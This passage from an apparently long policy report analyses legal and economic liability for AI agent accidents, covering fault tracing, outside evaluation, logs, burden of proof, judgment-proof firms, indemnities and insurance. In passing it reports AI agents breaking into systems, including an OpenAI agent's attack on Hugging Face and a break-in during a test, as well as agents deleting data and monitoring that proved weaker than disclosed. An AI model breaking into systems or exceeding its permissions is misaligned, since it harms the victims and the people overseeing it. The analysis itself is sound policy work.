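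*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing failures by hand as prohibitively expensive, which is true for a company with thousands to debug but less so for a lawsuit. At $100 an hour, 27 minutes of an expert's time costs about $45, and a record seven times as long might cost about $320. That is worth paying over a $200,000 loss, but not over a lost place in a fitness class.

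The bigger limitation is that finding the faulty agent doesn't identify the faulty firm. In most of the Who&When teams, every agent ran on the same OpenAI model. The error might have come from the model, the instructions somebody gave that agent, or a tool it used. A court would still have to decide which of these layers was at fault, because the benchmark doesn't trace errors beyond the agent.

### How much an outside evaluator can verify

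A court can appoint an expert, so it matters how much an expert can learn. METR's reviews of Anthropic are a good test because METR knows the field well and Anthropic cooperated. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

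They thought the claim was probably correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They were much less impressed by the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer or court relying on the public version would therefore probably have overestimated the monitoring.

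A record without accidents is also weak evidence if nobody has searched for them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody yet knew about the January break-in by an early version of that model. The break-in happened during a test, so METR's statement about public use was still correct.

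Anthropic has since expanded METR's access. On 15 October, it began giving six METR staff almost the same use of its internal systems as its own risk team has (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ["Anthropic gives six METR evaluators staff-level access, without a veto on publishing risk analysis"]). Using extensive private data, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

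In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore can't check that evidence. A judge could read it in private but would still face uncertainty about what it shows, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

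An ordinary lawsuit involves an easier question than whether a model could cause a catastrophe. An expert can often establish whether a host screened a particular command or whether a sandbox was closed. Training is harder to assess as a precaution. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make safety claims that others can verify or refute, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. A negligence standard for post-trainers would need safety claims that others can check.

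### Logs, reports and court orders

Logs are the cheapest way to settle disputes about what happened. AISI ran its own tests, so it had the records and could publish its account on 4 August without waiting for the developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed eleven weeks later. But in the PocketOS case, the session log belonged to other firms.

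Each firm's log covers only its own layer. A host records a session, while a tool provider records a token, and the two records may share only a timestamp. If each command carried a reference number from the host to the tool provider, an investigator could match the records quickly. Even a complete set of records would show what the agent did but would not establish why.

Logs also have to survive until somebody asks for them. On 3 August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve every record of the Hugging Face attack and asked for records of any earlier case in which an OpenAI agent had broken into a system. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* calls the preservation demand the standard first step before litigation. Unlike state officials, a car-rental customer who lost a Saturday probably can't afford to make such demands credibly.

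Incident reports help victims who don't know they have been harmed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to disclose AI cyberattacks. California already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but its definition of such incidents centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so the deadline never starts for incidents they don't discover.

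### Presuming what the victim cannot prove

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, an individual who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the maker to present technical material in an understandable form.

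The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use. Once the victim proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

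If a personal agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could point to an obvious malfunction without explaining how the model was trained. The agent's maker would then have a reason to keep good logs, because they might show that someone in the family had told the agent to delete the pictures. But a disclosure order covers only evidence the maker has, so a maker that never kept logs can't be penalised under this rule for failing to disclose them. A separate duty to keep logs would close that gap.

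Courts can sometimes reach a similar result without a statute. The law professor Anat Lior argues that they can infer fault from the circumstances of an accident, as they traditionally do under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The doctrine goes back to an English case of 1863 in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. Barrels don't usually fall unless someone is careless, so the owner had to explain the accident.

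The inference is strong only if careful firms rarely have such accidents, and it weakens as more firms take precautions. In the first example, an agent with no precautions had a 10 per cent chance of an accident each year, and one with a narrow token and a confirmation step had a 1 per cent chance. If half of firms take both precautions and the rest take neither, careless firms have 91 per cent of the accidents. If 95 per cent of firms take both, careless firms have only 34 per cent of the accidents.

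The doctrine also traditionally requires that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, but six layers share control of an agent. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the California Supreme Court relaxed that requirement for a patient who was injured while unconscious and could not know which of the doctors and nurses was responsible. It allowed an inference of fault against all of them, leaving each to explain what they had done. A victim of an agent is in much the same position, but a court might hesitate to apply this inference to a cloud company and a model developer that have never dealt with each other, especially since a careful firm might be unable to prove that it was careful.

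### Whether liability discourages firms from looking

Requiring firms to report what they find can make them less willing to search. As an example with invented figures, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer's records contain an unnoticed break-in that did $500,000 of damage. Searching the records costs $10,000. If the developer does nothing, the victim has a 5 per cent chance of tracing the break-in.

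| What the developer does | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Does not search | $2,500 |
| Searches, with no duty to report | $12,500 |
| Searches, with a duty to report and pay | $60,000 |

Without a reporting duty, the developer searches if what it learns is worth more than $10,000 to it. With the duty, the threshold rises to $57,500. The $47,500 difference is the damages it would otherwise probably have escaped. If victims always traced break-ins themselves, the duty would add nothing to the cost of searching. Better logs on the victims' side therefore make the duty discourage searching less, as well as helping with proof.

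Negligence law can make firms more reluctant to look for dangers, because a firm that finds a danger and doesn't fix it looks worse in court than one that never knew. Courts can counter this by asking what a reasonable firm would have found, as long as they can determine how much searching was reasonable.

Companies' conduct has been more encouraging. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins and then searched about 3,400 times as many records, although its victims seemed unlikely to find out. It had reasons that the example leaves out, such as its reputation, the attention on the industry after OpenAI's disclosure, and the need to fix its training. A less prominent firm might not have those reasons. It is also unclear whether a company would search as widely after receiving a letter like the one the attorneys general sent to OpenAI, since their request would cover any earlier break-in it found.

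Leniency is an imperfect fix. If the law halved the damages for incidents that a firm found and reported itself, searching in the example would still cost $35,000, compared with $2,500 for doing nothing. Waiving the damages would reduce that cost to $10,000, but would leave victims without compensation and weaken the incentive to prevent break-ins. If the law instead penalised firms that didn't look, their damages would have to rise from $500,000 to $12 million before doing nothing cost as much as searching.

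Requiring the search itself looks more practical. An inspector can easily check whether a company searched its records, and in the example a fine of more than $57,500 would be enough to make the company search if it were sure to be fined for not doing so. Lawmakers could also separate investigating an accident from assigning blame for it, as the United States does for air accidents. US courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in a suit for damages. Victims still have to prove their case, but they know the accident happened and can seek the underlying facts.

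## Firms that cannot pay, contracts that shift liability, and insurance

A victim can find out what happened, prove it in court and still collect very little because the firm at fault has hardly any money. Economists call such a firm *judgment-proof*. It also has little reason to prevent harm if it could never pay the damages.

### Why firms with few assets take too little care

Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $50 million loss. The expected harm is $500,000, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so under strict liability it expects to pay only $10,000. A $50,000 precaution that halved the risk would prevent $250,000 of expected harm but save the firm only $5,000 in expected liability, so the firm wouldn't buy it.

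Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm with assets *y* treats any liability above *y* as equal to *y*. It therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) min(*y*, *h*), where min(*y*, *h*) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. The firm in the example behaves as if it were liable for a fixed 2 per cent of the loss.

The incentive to make a loss smaller can disappear. Reducing the $50 million loss to $10 million would prevent $400,000 of expected harm a year but save the firm nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it. This matters for agents because backups and spending limits work mainly by making losses smaller.

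Under strict liability, the earlier firm with the $200,000 accident buys the $1,000 narrow token only if it has more than about $17,000 to lose, and the $3,000 confirmation step only if it has more than $100,000. Under negligence, it takes both precautions once it has more than $75,000, because meeting the standard frees it from liability. With less than that, it chooses to be negligent and takes the same care as it would under strict liability.

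Shavell's proof that negligence does better here assumes that care takes effort but no money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that strict liability can produce more care if care costs money. A firm that might go bankrupt can't lose in an accident what it has already spent on precautions, so precautions are slightly cheaper for it. In this example, accounting for this effect moves each threshold by at most about $1,000, so negligence still does better.

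Firms with few assets also run too many agents. If the same firm had only $20,000, it would buy the token and expect to pay $800 in damages, for a total of $1,800 a year. The total cost to society would be $9,000 a year. The firm would therefore run an agent worth $3,000 a year, even though the agent would do more harm than good.

Liability may give a small tool provider no incentive to take precautions. In the example with 10,000 deployments, about 100 accidents a year cost $20 million, and delaying deletions reduces that to $4 million. If a tool provider with $2 million were liable for all the losses, it would go bankrupt with or without the delay, so it would gain nothing by spending $0.5 million on one. But if a sandbox already stopped 70 per cent of the accidents, the delay would reduce the losses from $6 million to $1.2 million. The provider would then pay $1.7 million, including the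 cost of the delay, and survive. A precaution in one layer can thus make liability an effective incentive for a firm in another.

Liability can also discourage useful work without making anyone more careful. A volunteer who maintains free software earns nothing from it, so even a 1 per cent chance of losing $20,000 in savings might be enough to make them stop publishing. Users would then lose the software.

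Even the largest developers could be unable to pay for a catastrophe. If a developer with $100 billion had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be $1 billion, but the developer would expect to pay only $100 million. Strict liability for such disasters, which the Future of Life Institute proposes, couldn't make a developer pay more than it has.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

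Character.AI, which runs entertainment chatbots, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families had sued it, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. The chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties.

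By early December, Character.ai had chosen two winning bids in its bankruptcy auction. Its statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), puts the bid for the platform at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. A court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

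The two bids come to about $52 million. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million of debt when it filed, so little may be left after that debt is paid. Bankruptcy costs come out of the same money, and the families' claims would add to the debt unless the reported debt figure already includes them.

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the buyer can run the platform without taking on most of the old claims. People with claims against the company would have to rely on the sale proceeds and any insurance it had. If, for example, $30 million remained for ordinary creditors with $120 million of claims, each would receive 25 cents on the dollar.

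The case doesn't show that lawsuits alone can bankrupt an AI company. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that also cites high costs, and Law360 reports that the company attributed the bankruptcy to development costs. The alleged harm also came from conversations, not from an agent's actions. But claims against an agent company could exceed its assets in the same way. A start-up may have plenty of investors' money when it chooses its safeguards and very little when a court decides what it owes. Its incentive to be careful weakens as the money runs out.

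### Model makers nobody can sue

A wealthy firm can also escape liability if the victim can't bring it to court. Anyone can publish a model's weights under a false name, and a foreign developer may have no assets a local court can seize. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the *disappearing defendant* problem and distinguish it from the judgment-proof problem.

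The two problems need different remedies. Higher damages can make up for cases where a wealthy firm escapes liability, but however high they are, they have no effect on a firm that already can't pay or a developer nobody can ever identify.

Charging only developers would therefore exempt the makers of some open-weight models in practice. It could also help them compete, because their prices wouldn't have to cover the cost of accidents. In the earlier example, a safer model saved a liable business $2,000 a year in expected damages. If that model costs $1,500 and an unreachable maker offers the riskier one for free, a liable business still gains by choosing the safer model, but a business that owes nothing for accidents saves $1,500 by choosing the free one.

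The AI LEAD Act, the 2025 Senate bill, partly addresses this. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer that isn't separately liable could ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. A deployer that chose an anonymous developer's model couldn't rely on this provision. This would give businesses a reason to check who made a model before using it, although the bill makes deployers liable only in limited circumstances.

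A company that hosts open weights is usually easier to find than the model's maker, and Hua and Spier's analysis supports making the host pay part of the damages that its customers can't. But a customer can also run the weights on its own machines, where no host sees the commands. Prevention then depends on the deployer and on the services the agent calls, whose controls work no matter who made the model.

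### How contracts move the cost

Firms in the agent stack often agree in advance on who will bear a loss. A *liability cap* limits what one firm can recover from another. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another firm's losses, including damages that firm owes to outsiders. Neither normally binds a victim who never signed the contract, but both affect which firm ends up paying.

Coase's argument about costless bargaining also applies to these agreements, but Li, Faure and Havu (2022) point out in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* that some of the firms behind an AI system often know more about it than others.

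An indemnity can improve prevention when it moves the loss to a firm that can prevent it cheaply. In the example with 10,000 deployments, each deployment causes $2,000 of expected harm a year, and the deployer can prevent 90 per cent of it for $400. Suppose the law makes the developer pay and no other layer acts. If a deployer with enough money agrees to indemnify the developer, the deployer takes the precautions and expects to pay $600, made up of $400 for the precautions and $200 for the remaining harm. Both firms gain if the developer lowers its price by between $600 and $2,000.

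The same indemnity fails if the deployer has only $10,000, because it then expects to pay just $100 a year. The $400 precautions would save it only $90, so it doesn't take them. If victims can still sue the developer, the developer pays most of each loss and has a reason to insist that its customers carry insurance. If victims can sue only the deployer, most of the loss goes uncompensated, and neither firm has much reason to prevent it.

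Liability caps can weaken a supplier's incentive to prevent accidents even when every customer is solvent. Software contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability at about a year's fees. Suppose the deployers compensate the victims of those 100 accidents a year and then try to recover the money from a tool provider that charges each of them $600 a year. With a cap at one year's fees, the provider pays at most $60,000 of the $20 million in losses. Delaying deletions would prevent 80 of the accidents but save the provider only $48,000, far less than the $500,000 cost.

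Raising the cap, rather than removing it, can be enough to restore the incentive. The tool provider would gain by adding the delay if it owed more than $6,250 per accident, about ten years' fees. The developer's training costs $3 million and prevents 50 accidents, so the developer would need to owe at least $60,000 per accident. A modest increase in a cap can therefore justify a cheap precaution at one layer but fall far short of justifying an expensive one at another.

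The argument for leaving liability caps alone, that a large customer can negotiate and pay for a higher one, holds only if the customer knows what it is buying. PocketOS did not know, and a customer that sees only a low price may accept a low cap without realising how much risk comes with it.

The Future of Life Institute argues that leading developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms. Its model bill would void contracts that make others indemnify a leading developer. The AI LEAD Act would go further in one respect. Terms that unreasonably restrict a developer's liability would be unenforceable for ordinary harms as well as disasters.

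A complete ban on indemnities would also block useful ones. A bank that decides which accounts an agent can reach should be able to accept liability for that decision in return for a lower price. A better rule would probably void an indemnity when it covers a model fault that the customer couldn't detect, or when the customer clearly couldn't pay. But courts would have to decide which indemnities met those conditions, and identifying a model fault is one of the hardest parts of an agent case.

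### Why the firms that most need insurance may not buy it

Liability insurance can cover damages that a firm couldn't pay alone. The insurer then has a reason to inspect the firm and charge less if it takes precautions. But firms with few assets have little reason to buy a policy. Shavell's example is someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. For this person, 70 per cent of the premium for full cover would go towards damages they could never have paid themselves. For the firm with $1 million facing a $50 million loss, the share is 98 per cent.

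Demand for liability insurance also depends on the liability rule. In Shavell's model, nobody buys it under negligence, because a firm that meets the standard of care owes nothing. A firm might still buy it if it were unsure how a court would judge its precautions, and that uncertainty is likely with agents.

An insurer that can observe a firm's precautions can restore much of the missing incentive to take them. The firm with $20,000 skips the $3,000 confirmation step because it would save the firm only $600 in expected damages. If the firm had to insure the full $200,000, a fair premium would be $8,000 with the narrow token alone and $2,000 with both precautions. The confirmation step would then save $6,000 in premiums, twice its cost.

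### What an insurer can see

Insurance works best, in Shavell's account, when an insurer can cheaply verify a safety device. It works worse when the risk depends on behaviour, such as how well a power company trains its operators. Agent stacks have both kinds of precaution:

| Easy for an insurer to check | Hard for an insurer to check |
|---|---|
| What each token permits | How closely people read approval requests |
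| Whether a backup can be restored | How carefully a developer trained the model |
| Whether a sandbox can reach the internet | How the model behaves in situations nobody tested |
| How many agents a firm runs | Whether staff will leave a new token in the wrong file |

Charging a premium for each agent is especially useful because courts rarely ask whether a firm ran too many. The premium makes the firm consider the harm that remains after reasonable care, as strict liability would. Past claims are less useful for insuring agents than for insuring cars, because a developer may replace a model before an insurer has a year of claims about it.

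Insurance can make matters worse when the insurer can't observe how careful the firm is. Full cover at a fixed premium would leave the firm with no reason to buy even the narrow token. The insurer can add a deductible, but it would have to exceed $100,000 to make the confirmation step worthwhile, and a small firm doesn't have that much.

Even partial cover can reduce care, because paying the premium leaves the insured person with less to lose. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) describes someone with $200,000 who might cause $1 million of harm. With $500,000 of cover, an accident would still bankrupt this person, but after paying a $30,000 premium, they would have only $170,000 to lose.

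Another difficulty is that thousands of businesses may use the same model, so one fault could hit them all. If 10,000 businesses each have an independent 1 per cent chance of losing $200,000 in a year, an insurer can expect claims of about $20 million a year and will rarely pay more than $25 million. If there is instead a 1 per cent chance that one fault causes that loss at every business, the average is still $20 million a year, but the insurer must pay $2 billion in a year when the fault occurs.

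An insurer facing that risk can cap its total payouts, or it can exclude agents from ordinary business policies and sell separate cover for them. A separate policy makes it easier to tie the premium to an agent's permissions. A small business that doesn't buy one is judgment-proof again, perhaps without realising that its ordinary policy no longer covers the agent.

### Insurance, minimum assets or a richer firm upstream

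A legislature could require firms to carry insurance, to own a minimum amount of assets, or to have a solvent supplier that pays whatever they can't. To compare these remedies, suppose a firm has $20,000 left after its bills and an agent worth $10,000 a year before the costs of precautions and accidents. The accident and precautions are the same as before. The net value below is what remains after subtracting the cost of all precautions and the expected harm, including harm to strangers.

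| Rule | What the firm does | Net value a year | Paid to the victim of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | Runs the agent with the token only | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Minimum assets of $200,000 | Can't run the agent | $0 | No accident |
| Full insurance, insurer sees precautions | Runs it with both precautions | $4,000 | $200,000 |
| Full insurance, insurer can't see them | Gives up the agent, because the premium is $20,000 | $0 | No accident |
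| Supplier pays the shortfall and sees precautions | Runs it with both precautions | $4,000 | $200,000 |
| Supplier pays the shortfall but can't see them | Runs it with the token only | $1,000 | $200,000 |

A minimum asset requirement excludes this firm even though it could easily pay for precautions and the $2,000 of expected harm that remains. Shavell makes the same objection, but shows that an asset requirement can still be better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe care, because it keeps out the firms with the least to lose without making the remaining firms less careful.

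Compulsory insurance and supplier liability work equally well if someone can see the precautions. If no one can, supplier liability works better than full insurance here because the firm still has its own $20,000 at stake. An insurance policy that made the firm pay the first $20,000 of a loss would produce the same result.

The choice therefore depends largely on what each party can observe. A model host sees an agent's commands, so it may be able to insist on safe behaviour more cheaply than an insurer that visits once a year. An insurer can test backups and tokens that a host never sees. A tool provider could check the tokens too, but it doesn't know what the agent is for. Making a supplier pay for harm also has a drawback, because the supplier may keep its assets low to limit what victims can recover. A cloud company could, for instance, sell its riskiest service through a subsidiary that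 owns very little.

Shavell adds that requirements to hold insurance or assets tend to be undesirable when a firm harms only its own customers, who can take the risk into account when they buy. The argument works only if customers understand the risk. It doesn't apply to strangers, such as the people at the rental counters, so a legislature might sensibly require cover for harm to strangers and leave losses between firms to their contracts.

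None of these remedies would cover a disaster larger than the combined assets of the developer, its suppliers and its insurers. Safety regulation can still help, because a firm must comply however few assets it has. Shavell warns, however, that the regulator's knowledge limits how good such rules can be, and that a firm that follows them doesn't pay for the harm that remains.
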